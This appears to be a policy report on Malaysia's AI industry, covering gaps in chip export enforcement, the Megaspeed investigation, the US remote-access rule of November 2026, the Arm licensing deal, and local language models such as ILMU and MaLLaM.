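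An export permit, however well drafted, covers only chips leaving Malaysia. The country does not require a licence to import AI chips, restrict remote access to them, or make data centres disclose their end users. The lack of import records hampers enforcement most, because inspectors who do not know how many chips came in cannot tell whether any have left. Johari, the trade minister, acknowledged this problem in Parliament on 1 December 2026. He had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysia lacked proper records of its own, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

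Malaysia made a wider promise in the trade agreement that Anwar and President Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. It agreed to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology, align with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. It is unclear how far this binds Malaysia today. On 1 December 2026, Anwar referred to "existing agreements" with the United States but also said the conditions on chips were still being negotiated. In any case, a promise between governments would not bind traders in Johor until Malaysia wrote it into its own law.

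### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese games business and has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia.

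According to the official account, the Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has led a criminal investigation since. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 17 November, announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

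Most public attention has gone to Alice Huang, whose relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to his brief resignation in November 2026. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Star's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this. Even if true, the allegation would not show where any chips went.

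Another New York Times report matters more for Malaysia. It said that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If so, Alibaba used the chips remotely, and they may never have left Johor. BIS's old advice suggests that this was lawful at the time. BIS now takes a tougher view of some past arrangements, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls its legal claims "contestable". Megaspeed says it takes US law seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. An independent count of the chips still in Johor would be the best available evidence of whether any were diverted.

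Malaysia's position shifted within days. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see what law to investigate it under. He was probably right about Malaysian law as it stood. Teoh reports that on 13 November MITI denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with Customs whether anybody had re-exported chips. The following week a deputy minister confirmed a review of shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

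On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies to its Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. One of the five, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS will refuse licence applications by default. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, it did not find that diversion had taken place. BIS listed one company, the Indonesian subsidiary PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, although MITI says the company does not operate there.

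MIDA then advised every data-centre operator in Malaysia not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. This is only advice, but an operator that needs American chips has good reason to follow it.

### The US rule of November 2026

A week before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security had released a much broader rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule imposes two main licence requirements, which the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out.

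Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them between companies there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement excludes buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, but this exclusion depends on reports from whoever exports or transfers the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reports are due monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

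The other requirement applies worldwide and concerns remote access. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to customers headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The customer's ultimate parent counts too, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is a Chinese customer for this purpose. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 TPP and says it will judge applications case by case.

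| Headquarters of the data-centre company | To obtain advanced chips in Malaysia | To serve Chinese customers above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence, but the sender reports monthly | Licence |
| Malaysia or another third country | Licence | Licence |
| China | Licence, as before | Licence |

The limit of 12 million TPP is low. It equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or 95 servers with the usual eight chips. Those servers would draw about one megawatt, while Johor alone has 1,110 MW of live capacity. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, around 330 chips would reach the limit. The 300 servers in the Wall Street Journal's story, if they held eight H100s each, would have had about three times the limit. A landlord could still rent to a small Chinese start-up without a licence, but probably not to a company that trains large models.

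According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing one cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running trained models.

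BIS also covered changes of use. A data centre in Johor that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese customer above the limit, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This seems to threaten their supply of new chips more than the chips they already have, though Morrison Foerster considers the provision's scope unclear.

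Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The exemption could cover much of what Chinese tenants do in Johor. But a tenant can use the same chips to recommend videos and, later that day, to train a language model, and its landlord may find it hard to tell which it is doing.

### Malaysia's response and the effect on investment

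Malaysia began considering a law a few days before the US rule came out. Johari said on 12 November that the law would let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build would have to disclose who will operate the site, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). These disclosures would supply some of the import records that MITI lacks. They would do less about remote access unless Parliament also required the names of tenants and their customers. A law that covered only new applicants would also miss the 55 data centres reportedly in operation.

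Johari said he wanted restricted chips to be imported for domestic use, not for re-export. A server in Johor used by a customer in Hangzhou meets that aim because it stays in Malaysia, but it may now breach the US rule. After the rule came out, Johari said operators should comply with it. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and what they mean for services to third parties, and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once he had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

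Anwar was more defiant. He told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as his answer to the November rule. But the condition he described covers where factories sell their chips, while the rule mainly covers which chips data centres may buy and whom they may serve. A smaller part of the rule tightens checks on companies that make or package advanced chips, and Malaysia has a large packaging industry. BIS does not need Malaysia's consent, because it can stop the chips at the American end. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

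Lenders reacted before the rule existed. In mid-November, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week the scandal broke, as investors tried to guess how much of its business came from Megaspeed. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. These are early guesses by people with an interest in the market, and much depends on how quickly BIS handles applications and how many it grants.

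### Is the US rule justified?

The US government's case on remote access is fairly strong. If the purpose of the controls is to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, it makes little sense to stop a chip at the Chinese border and then let the same developers use it from Beijing. BIS argues that such models could help China's military and intelligence services with weapons and cyber-espionage. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

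A reasonable argument against the rule is that the United States still has leverage over chips rented in Johor, because the operator needs US parts, software and future chips, and can cut off a customer on short notice. Chips smuggled into China are much harder to control. Chinese companies that lose their rentals may try harder to smuggle chips, or switch sooner to Chinese hardware such as Huawei's Ascend chips. The argument is weaker if Chinese chips cannot soon replace the lost computing power, because the rule should then slow Chinese developers down, at least for a while.

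The licence requirement for the five countries is harder to defend in its present form. It applies to every buyer without an American parent, even one with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian university or cloud company now has to wait for a US licence to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one. That gives American hyperscalers an advantage in Malaysia that has little to do with diversion. The drafting has also drawn criticism. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

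The public evidence that chips have left Malaysia for China is also thin, and consists mostly of allegations and unfinished investigations. But smugglers hide their shipments, and Malaysia has not kept the import records that could show the chips are still there. A register of chips by serial number, with occasional inspections, would cost little next to the RM123.5 billion of investment approved in nine months. It would also give Malaysia a much better case for asking BIS to take it off the list.

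## How much of its own AI is Malaysia building?

Malaysia is exposed to US export controls because foreign companies design and make the AI chips in its data centres. Officials and some Malaysian companies offer "sovereign AI" as a remedy, though they mean different things by it. The think tank ISIS Malaysia (2025) defines a sovereign AI cloud as infrastructure under government control that keeps data and computing power inside the country and subject to its laws. YTL AI Labs, which developed the ILMU language model, uses "sovereign" to describe a model that a private company trains and runs in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister used the word to describe DeepSeek, a Chinese model that a Malaysian company was hosting.

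Whether a country's AI is its own depends on who runs the data centre, who designed the chips, who trained the model and who controls the data. A country can control some of these without the others. For example, a Malaysian hospital could run a Chinese model on American chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre and still control its patients' records.

### From packaging chips to designing them

Malaysia already has a large semiconductor industry, but most of it handles the last steps of production, sealing finished silicon into packages and testing it. The Italian Foreign Ministry, citing MIDA, says Malaysia does about 13% of this work worldwide and supplies more than a fifth of US chip imports. But packaging is less profitable than design, and most of the value of an AI chip goes to companies such as Nvidia that design it.

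Anwar launched the National Semiconductor Strategy on 28 May 2024 to move Malaysian companies towards design. The strategy runs for ten years in three phases, according to MIDA's *National Semiconductor Strategy to guide industry up value chain* (2024). In the first, Malaysia modernises its packaging plants, expands its fabs (the factories that make the chips) and seeks RM500 billion of investment. TechNode Global (2024) reports that the government wants domestic investors to focus on design, advanced packaging and equipment, and foreign investors to focus on fabs and equipment.

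In the second phase, the government wants at least ten Malaysian firms in design and advanced packaging with revenues of RM1 billion to RM4.7 billion, and another 100 chip-related firms with revenues close to RM1 billion. In the third, it hopes to persuade buyers of advanced chips to manufacture in Malaysia. Anwar named Apple, Huawei and Lenovo, according to Bernama. Attracting all three would depend on Malaysia staying on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The government promised at least RM25 billion in support and the training of 60,000 engineers.

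By March 2025 the strategy had brought in RM63 billion in investment, about an eighth of the first-phase target, according to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia secures RM63 billion investments under National Semiconductor Strategy* (2025). Only RM5 billion of that was domestic, which is a poor start for a plan to build up Malaysian firms. One of the main projects, the German company Infineon's factory, makes silicon carbide chips, which control electrical power and are not AI processors.

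Training figures are harder to interpret. MITI counted 13,679 engineers trained and working in the industry by November 2025, nearly a quarter of the target, according to The Vibes' *Nearly 14,000 engineers trained under semiconductor sector following National Strategy launch* (2025). But a sponsored article on the Reuters website gave a total of 4,557 engineers and technical staff as of 3 September. The total is unlikely to have tripled in eleven weeks, so the two counts probably cover different programmes. Totals for late 2026 are hard to find.

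### The agreement with Arm

The government's most direct attempt to create chip designers is its agreement with Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs, normally to chip companies. In March 2025 the Malaysian state agreed to pay Arm US$250 million over ten years for seven high-end designs, which it would make available to local firms (Fortune, 2025).

The agreement covers two kinds of access to Arm's technology. The first is a licence for a Compute Subsystem, a large, partly finished piece of a chip. Flaherty's *Malaysia taps ARM for $250m chip boost* explains that it combines processor cores with memory and other blocks that Arm has already made to work together. A small company can license one and concentrate on what makes its own chip different. The second, Flexible Access, lets companies experiment with a range of Arm designs before paying for the ones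 they use. Arm will also train 10,000 people.

Malaysia hopes to produce its own GPUs within five to ten years, according to a Reuters report by Azhar. Arm's designs would provide only part of what it needs. The data-centre designs that Flaherty mentions are for general-purpose processors, which work alongside AI chips rather than replacing them, and Arm developed its Immortalis GPUs mainly for phone graphics. A competitor to Nvidia would also need software that AI developers were willing to use. It would need a factory able to make the chip too, and the most advanced factories are in Taiwan.

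The agreement costs US$25 million a year, a small sum for a government that has promised the industry RM25 billion. Its goal is to create ten Malaysian chip companies with annual revenues of US$1.5 billion to US$2 billion each (roughly RM6.7 billion to RM8.9 billion), well above the range the government had set in its strategy ten months earlier. Arm usually earns a royalty on each chip that a customer sells, but it declined to tell Fortune whether it would do so here. If it does, Malaysian companies will keep paying a foreign designer for each chip they sell.

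Training is the most visible result so far. Arm arranged for one of its staff to lecture on chip design at Monash University Malaysia from March to November 2026. It is unclear whether any company has turned one of the seven designs into a finished chip. Complex processors often take several years to develop, so the lack of a finished chip would not yet mean the agreement had failed.

### The Huawei announcement of May 2025

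Buying AI chips from China is the obvious alternative to depending on American ones. Malaysia's government appeared to choose it for about a day.

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Its first announcement said the warning applied to using the chips "anywhere in the world", but the department soon removed that phrase.

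On 19 May Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". She said that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, according to prepared remarks that Bloomberg saw and the Taipei Times (2025) carried. The existing system had only eight Ascend chips, about as many as a single server holds, on which a Malaysian company, Skyvast, was running a cloud service, according to Developing Telecoms. The service hosted DeepSeek, which Teo called the first sovereign language model deployed in Malaysia on a national scale.

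David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used the announcement to defend President Trump's decision to drop Biden-era limits on American chip exports. He said the change had come "just in time", as Malay Mail (2025) reports. He argued that countries unable to buy from Nvidia would turn to Huawei.

On 20 May Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. That statement is hard to reconcile with the eight chips Teo described, unless Huawei had lent them or supplied them some other way.

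On 21 May MITI called the project a private initiative between Skyvast and Huawei, outside any agreement between governments (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025). The ministry also asserted Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). The same day, China's commerce ministry responded to the American guidance by warning that people who helped enforce it could break Chinese law. Fortune (2025) suggested that buyers of AI chips might soon have to choose between Nvidia and Huawei.

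There is no public evidence that the American government asked for the retraction, but the timing suggests that Malaysian officials feared its reaction. It is also unclear what happened to the 3,000 units. The episode suggests that using Huawei is a risky way for Malaysia to avoid American controls, at least while most of its data centres need Nvidia's chips and American investment.

### ILMU

ILMU, the best-known Malaysian language model, began as a student project. In early 2023 three final-year students at Universiti Malaya set out to study why ChatGPT makes things up. By the end of that year YTL AI Labs was leading a much larger effort with the university, according to an interview with Chan Chee Seng, the professor in charge, in w.media's *ILMU* (2025). Anwar launched the model on 12 August 2025. It handles text, speech and images, and its developers trained it for Malay, Manglish (Malaysian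 English) and dialects such as Kelantanese.

Malay data is difficult to collect. *Large Malaysian Language Model Based on Mistral for Enhanced Local Language Understanding* (2024) reports that Malay made up only 0.0742% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Chan's team combined public and licensed text with school materials, literature, recordings of Malaysian accents, and artificial examples made with human help.

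Chan says that the team built ILMU from scratch and did not adapt another company's model. But a blogger at Daily Jin AI Trivia guessed in *YTL AI Lab launches ILMU AI Model fine-tuned for Malay language* (2025) that it came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and the model directory ApX lists it as a version of DeepSeek-V3. These accounts contradict each other, and neither is good evidence. Chan's claim is at least plausible given the computing power he reports. He says the team used well over 100 GPU nodes, which would be well over 800 chips if each node held the usual eight, enough to train a fairly large model in a few months. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because YTL offers ILMU only through a closed interface and neither its size nor its architecture appears to be public.

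YTL has been more open about a later model, ILMU-Nemo-30B, which it announced in March 2026. It made the model by training one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models further on Malaysian data, according to The Star's *YTL AI Labs partners Nvidia to boost Malaysia’s AI capabilities* (2026). Engineers from both companies worked on it. The model was probably based on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, and Nvidia does not list Malay among the languages Nano supports. A related model runs ILMU Claw, a service for building AI agents for tasks such as ordering groceries.

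Adapting a foreign model is sensible engineering, because someone else has already paid for the most expensive training. Singapore does it too, and AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a publicly funded model for the region's languages, starts from Alibaba's Qwen. But adapting foreign models makes "built by Malaysians" a less accurate description of some ILMU products than of others.

### How good is its Malay?

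YTL's main evidence is MalayMMLU, a test of 24,213 questions from the Malaysian primary and secondary school curriculum. ILMU scored 86.98% at its launch, against 84.98% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Seasia's *Malaysia unveils ILMU, Its 1st homegrown multimodal AI*. The following month Chan gave ILMU's score as 87.2% and said it had also beaten GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

The developer produced both these results and the test. Poh, Yang and colleagues (2024) present the test in *MalayMMLU*, and their team includes Chan, the three former students and Foong Chee Mun, the chief executive of YTL AI Labs. Their involvement does not make the questions bad, and anyone can run them, since they have been public since 2024. But ILMU's training data included material that follows the same school curriculum, so a two-point lead over a general model that nobody had prepared for the subject is fairly small.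 The lead is also little evidence of how well ILMU handles dialects or speech, where a local model should have its biggest advantage.

Another Malay test supports the view that large general models need little local training to handle standard Malay. *MERaLiON-TextLLM* (2025) compared models on questions translated into several languages. GPT-4o scored 90.7% in Malay, only slightly below its 92.7% in English. The small models tuned for South-east Asia scored between 61% and 73%, and one of them, a Singaporean version of Google's Gemma 2, did slightly worse in Malay than the original Gemma 2. Size explains much of the gap with GPT-4o, since the regional models had only seven to nine billion parameters, but the Gemma result suggests that local training does not always improve a model.

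YTL also said at the launch that ILMU matched GPT-4o at following complicated instructions. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 the week before. The leading models of late 2026 have probably overtaken the 2025 version of ILMU on MalayMMLU, since GPT-4o was close behind it, but their scores are hard to find.

### Who uses it?

YTL has offered ILMU to many people, mostly through its own businesses. Ryt Bank, which YTL part-owns, uses it for customer services. In June 2026 YTL offered the chatbot, ILMUchat, to the more than three million subscribers of its mobile network, Yes, with a free upgrade to a plan that costs others RM50 a month (Yes, 2026). A government-backed programme then set out to give 100,000 Malaysians aged 18 to 30 the same plan free for three months (Alif, 2026).

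SoyaCincau's *Cikgu ILMU* (2026) describes a free homework helper that YTL added in November and that follows the school syllabus. This seems a good use for a model whose developers collected so much school material. But all these figures measure how many people could use ILMU, and public counts of regular users are hard to find. People who keep paying RM50 a month when they could use ChatGPT would be better evidence of ILMU's quality than free accounts.

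### Mesolitica's open models

A much smaller company, Mesolitica, was training Malay models before ILMU and gave them away. *MaLLaM* (Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues, 2024) describes three models with 1.1, 3 and 5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 90 billion tokens (short pieces of text). According to Chan, Mesolitica used about ten nodes of Nvidia's A100 chips, a tenth or less of what ILMU used. The paper reports that the models performed competitively with ChatGPT-3.5 in Malay, but this too is a developer's claim, and ChatGPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. Mesolitica also adapted a model from the French company Mistral.

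None of these can compete with a current commercial model, but anyone may download, inspect and alter them, which nobody outside YTL can do with ILMU. Other researchers also use Mesolitica's data. *Transport and Merge* (2026), a study of ways to combine different models, used one of Mesolitica's datasets for Malay. For a language with so little text online, a good open dataset may be more useful than any one model, because any developer can use it to improve their own model's Malay.

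### The sovereign AI cloud

The largest public allocation for sovereign AI is for infrastructure. Anwar announced RM2 billion for a sovereign AI cloud in the 2026 budget, which he presented in October 2025. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the country's telecoms regulator, will develop it, according to Sinar Daily's *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'*. The Vibes reported that NAIO received RM20 million in the same budget.

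RM2 billion is a large sum for a government computing service but very little by the standards of Johor's data centres. It is a tenth of the announced value of YTL's project with Nvidia in Kulai, and less than 2% of the data-centre investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud could plausibly run models for ministries, courts and hospitals, but it could not compete with the laboratories that train the most capable models.

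Supporters argue for the cloud mainly as a way to control data. A consultant told Bernama that it would keep data within Malaysia's borders and under its law. Location alone does not guarantee this control, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities obtain court orders for data that American companies hold abroad. In July 2026 the commission and the national cyber security agency signed a memorandum with IBM, an American company, on sovereign AI and quantum computing (IBM, 2026). Whether this weakens Malaysia's control depends on whether IBM only supplies technology or also holds data and encryption keys. It is unclear how much of the cloud has been built.

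### How independent would this make Malaysia?

Each of the main projects depends on a foreign company for at least one layer.

| Project | Who runs the servers | Chips | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILMU | YTL | Nvidia | Malaysian, according to its developers |
| ILMU-Nemo-30B | YTL | Nvidia | Nvidia's, with further training on Malaysian data |
| Skyvast's cloud, as announced | Skyvast | Huawei | DeepSeek's |
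| MaLLaM | Users, on their own machines | Nvidia, for training | Mesolitica's |

Foong argues that sovereign AI is a matter of resilience. He told Free Malaysia Today (*Malaysia levels up its AI game with ILMU Claw*, 2026) that if government offices relied on OpenAI for half their work and the United States withdrew the service, that work would be "stranded". He is right that a model running in Kulai would survive a sudden cut-off, because Washington cannot easily switch off chips that Malaysia already has. But those chips wear out and become obsolete, and since the US rule of November 2026 a Malaysian company such as YTL needs an American licence to buy more. Such a model would usefully give Malaysia a few years to adjust to a dispute with the United States, but it would not make the country independent.

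Malaysia can gain the language and data benefits of its own AI without making chips. A model that understands an elderly patient speaking Kelantanese would be useful on any hardware, and large foreign companies have little commercial reason to perfect one. A hospital also has good reason to keep its records on a server subject only to Malaysian courts. The work has also trained people, including the students who started ILMU and later helped write a test that researchers abroad now use.

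Malaysia could get most of these benefits without training large models from scratch. Ministries could keep copies of several open models, American and Chinese, on servers in Malaysia and adapt them with Malaysian data. If one supplier stopped releasing new versions, the ministries could switch to another. Public money might achieve more if spent on what foreign developers are least likely to provide, such as recordings of dialects and independent tests of how well any model handles them.
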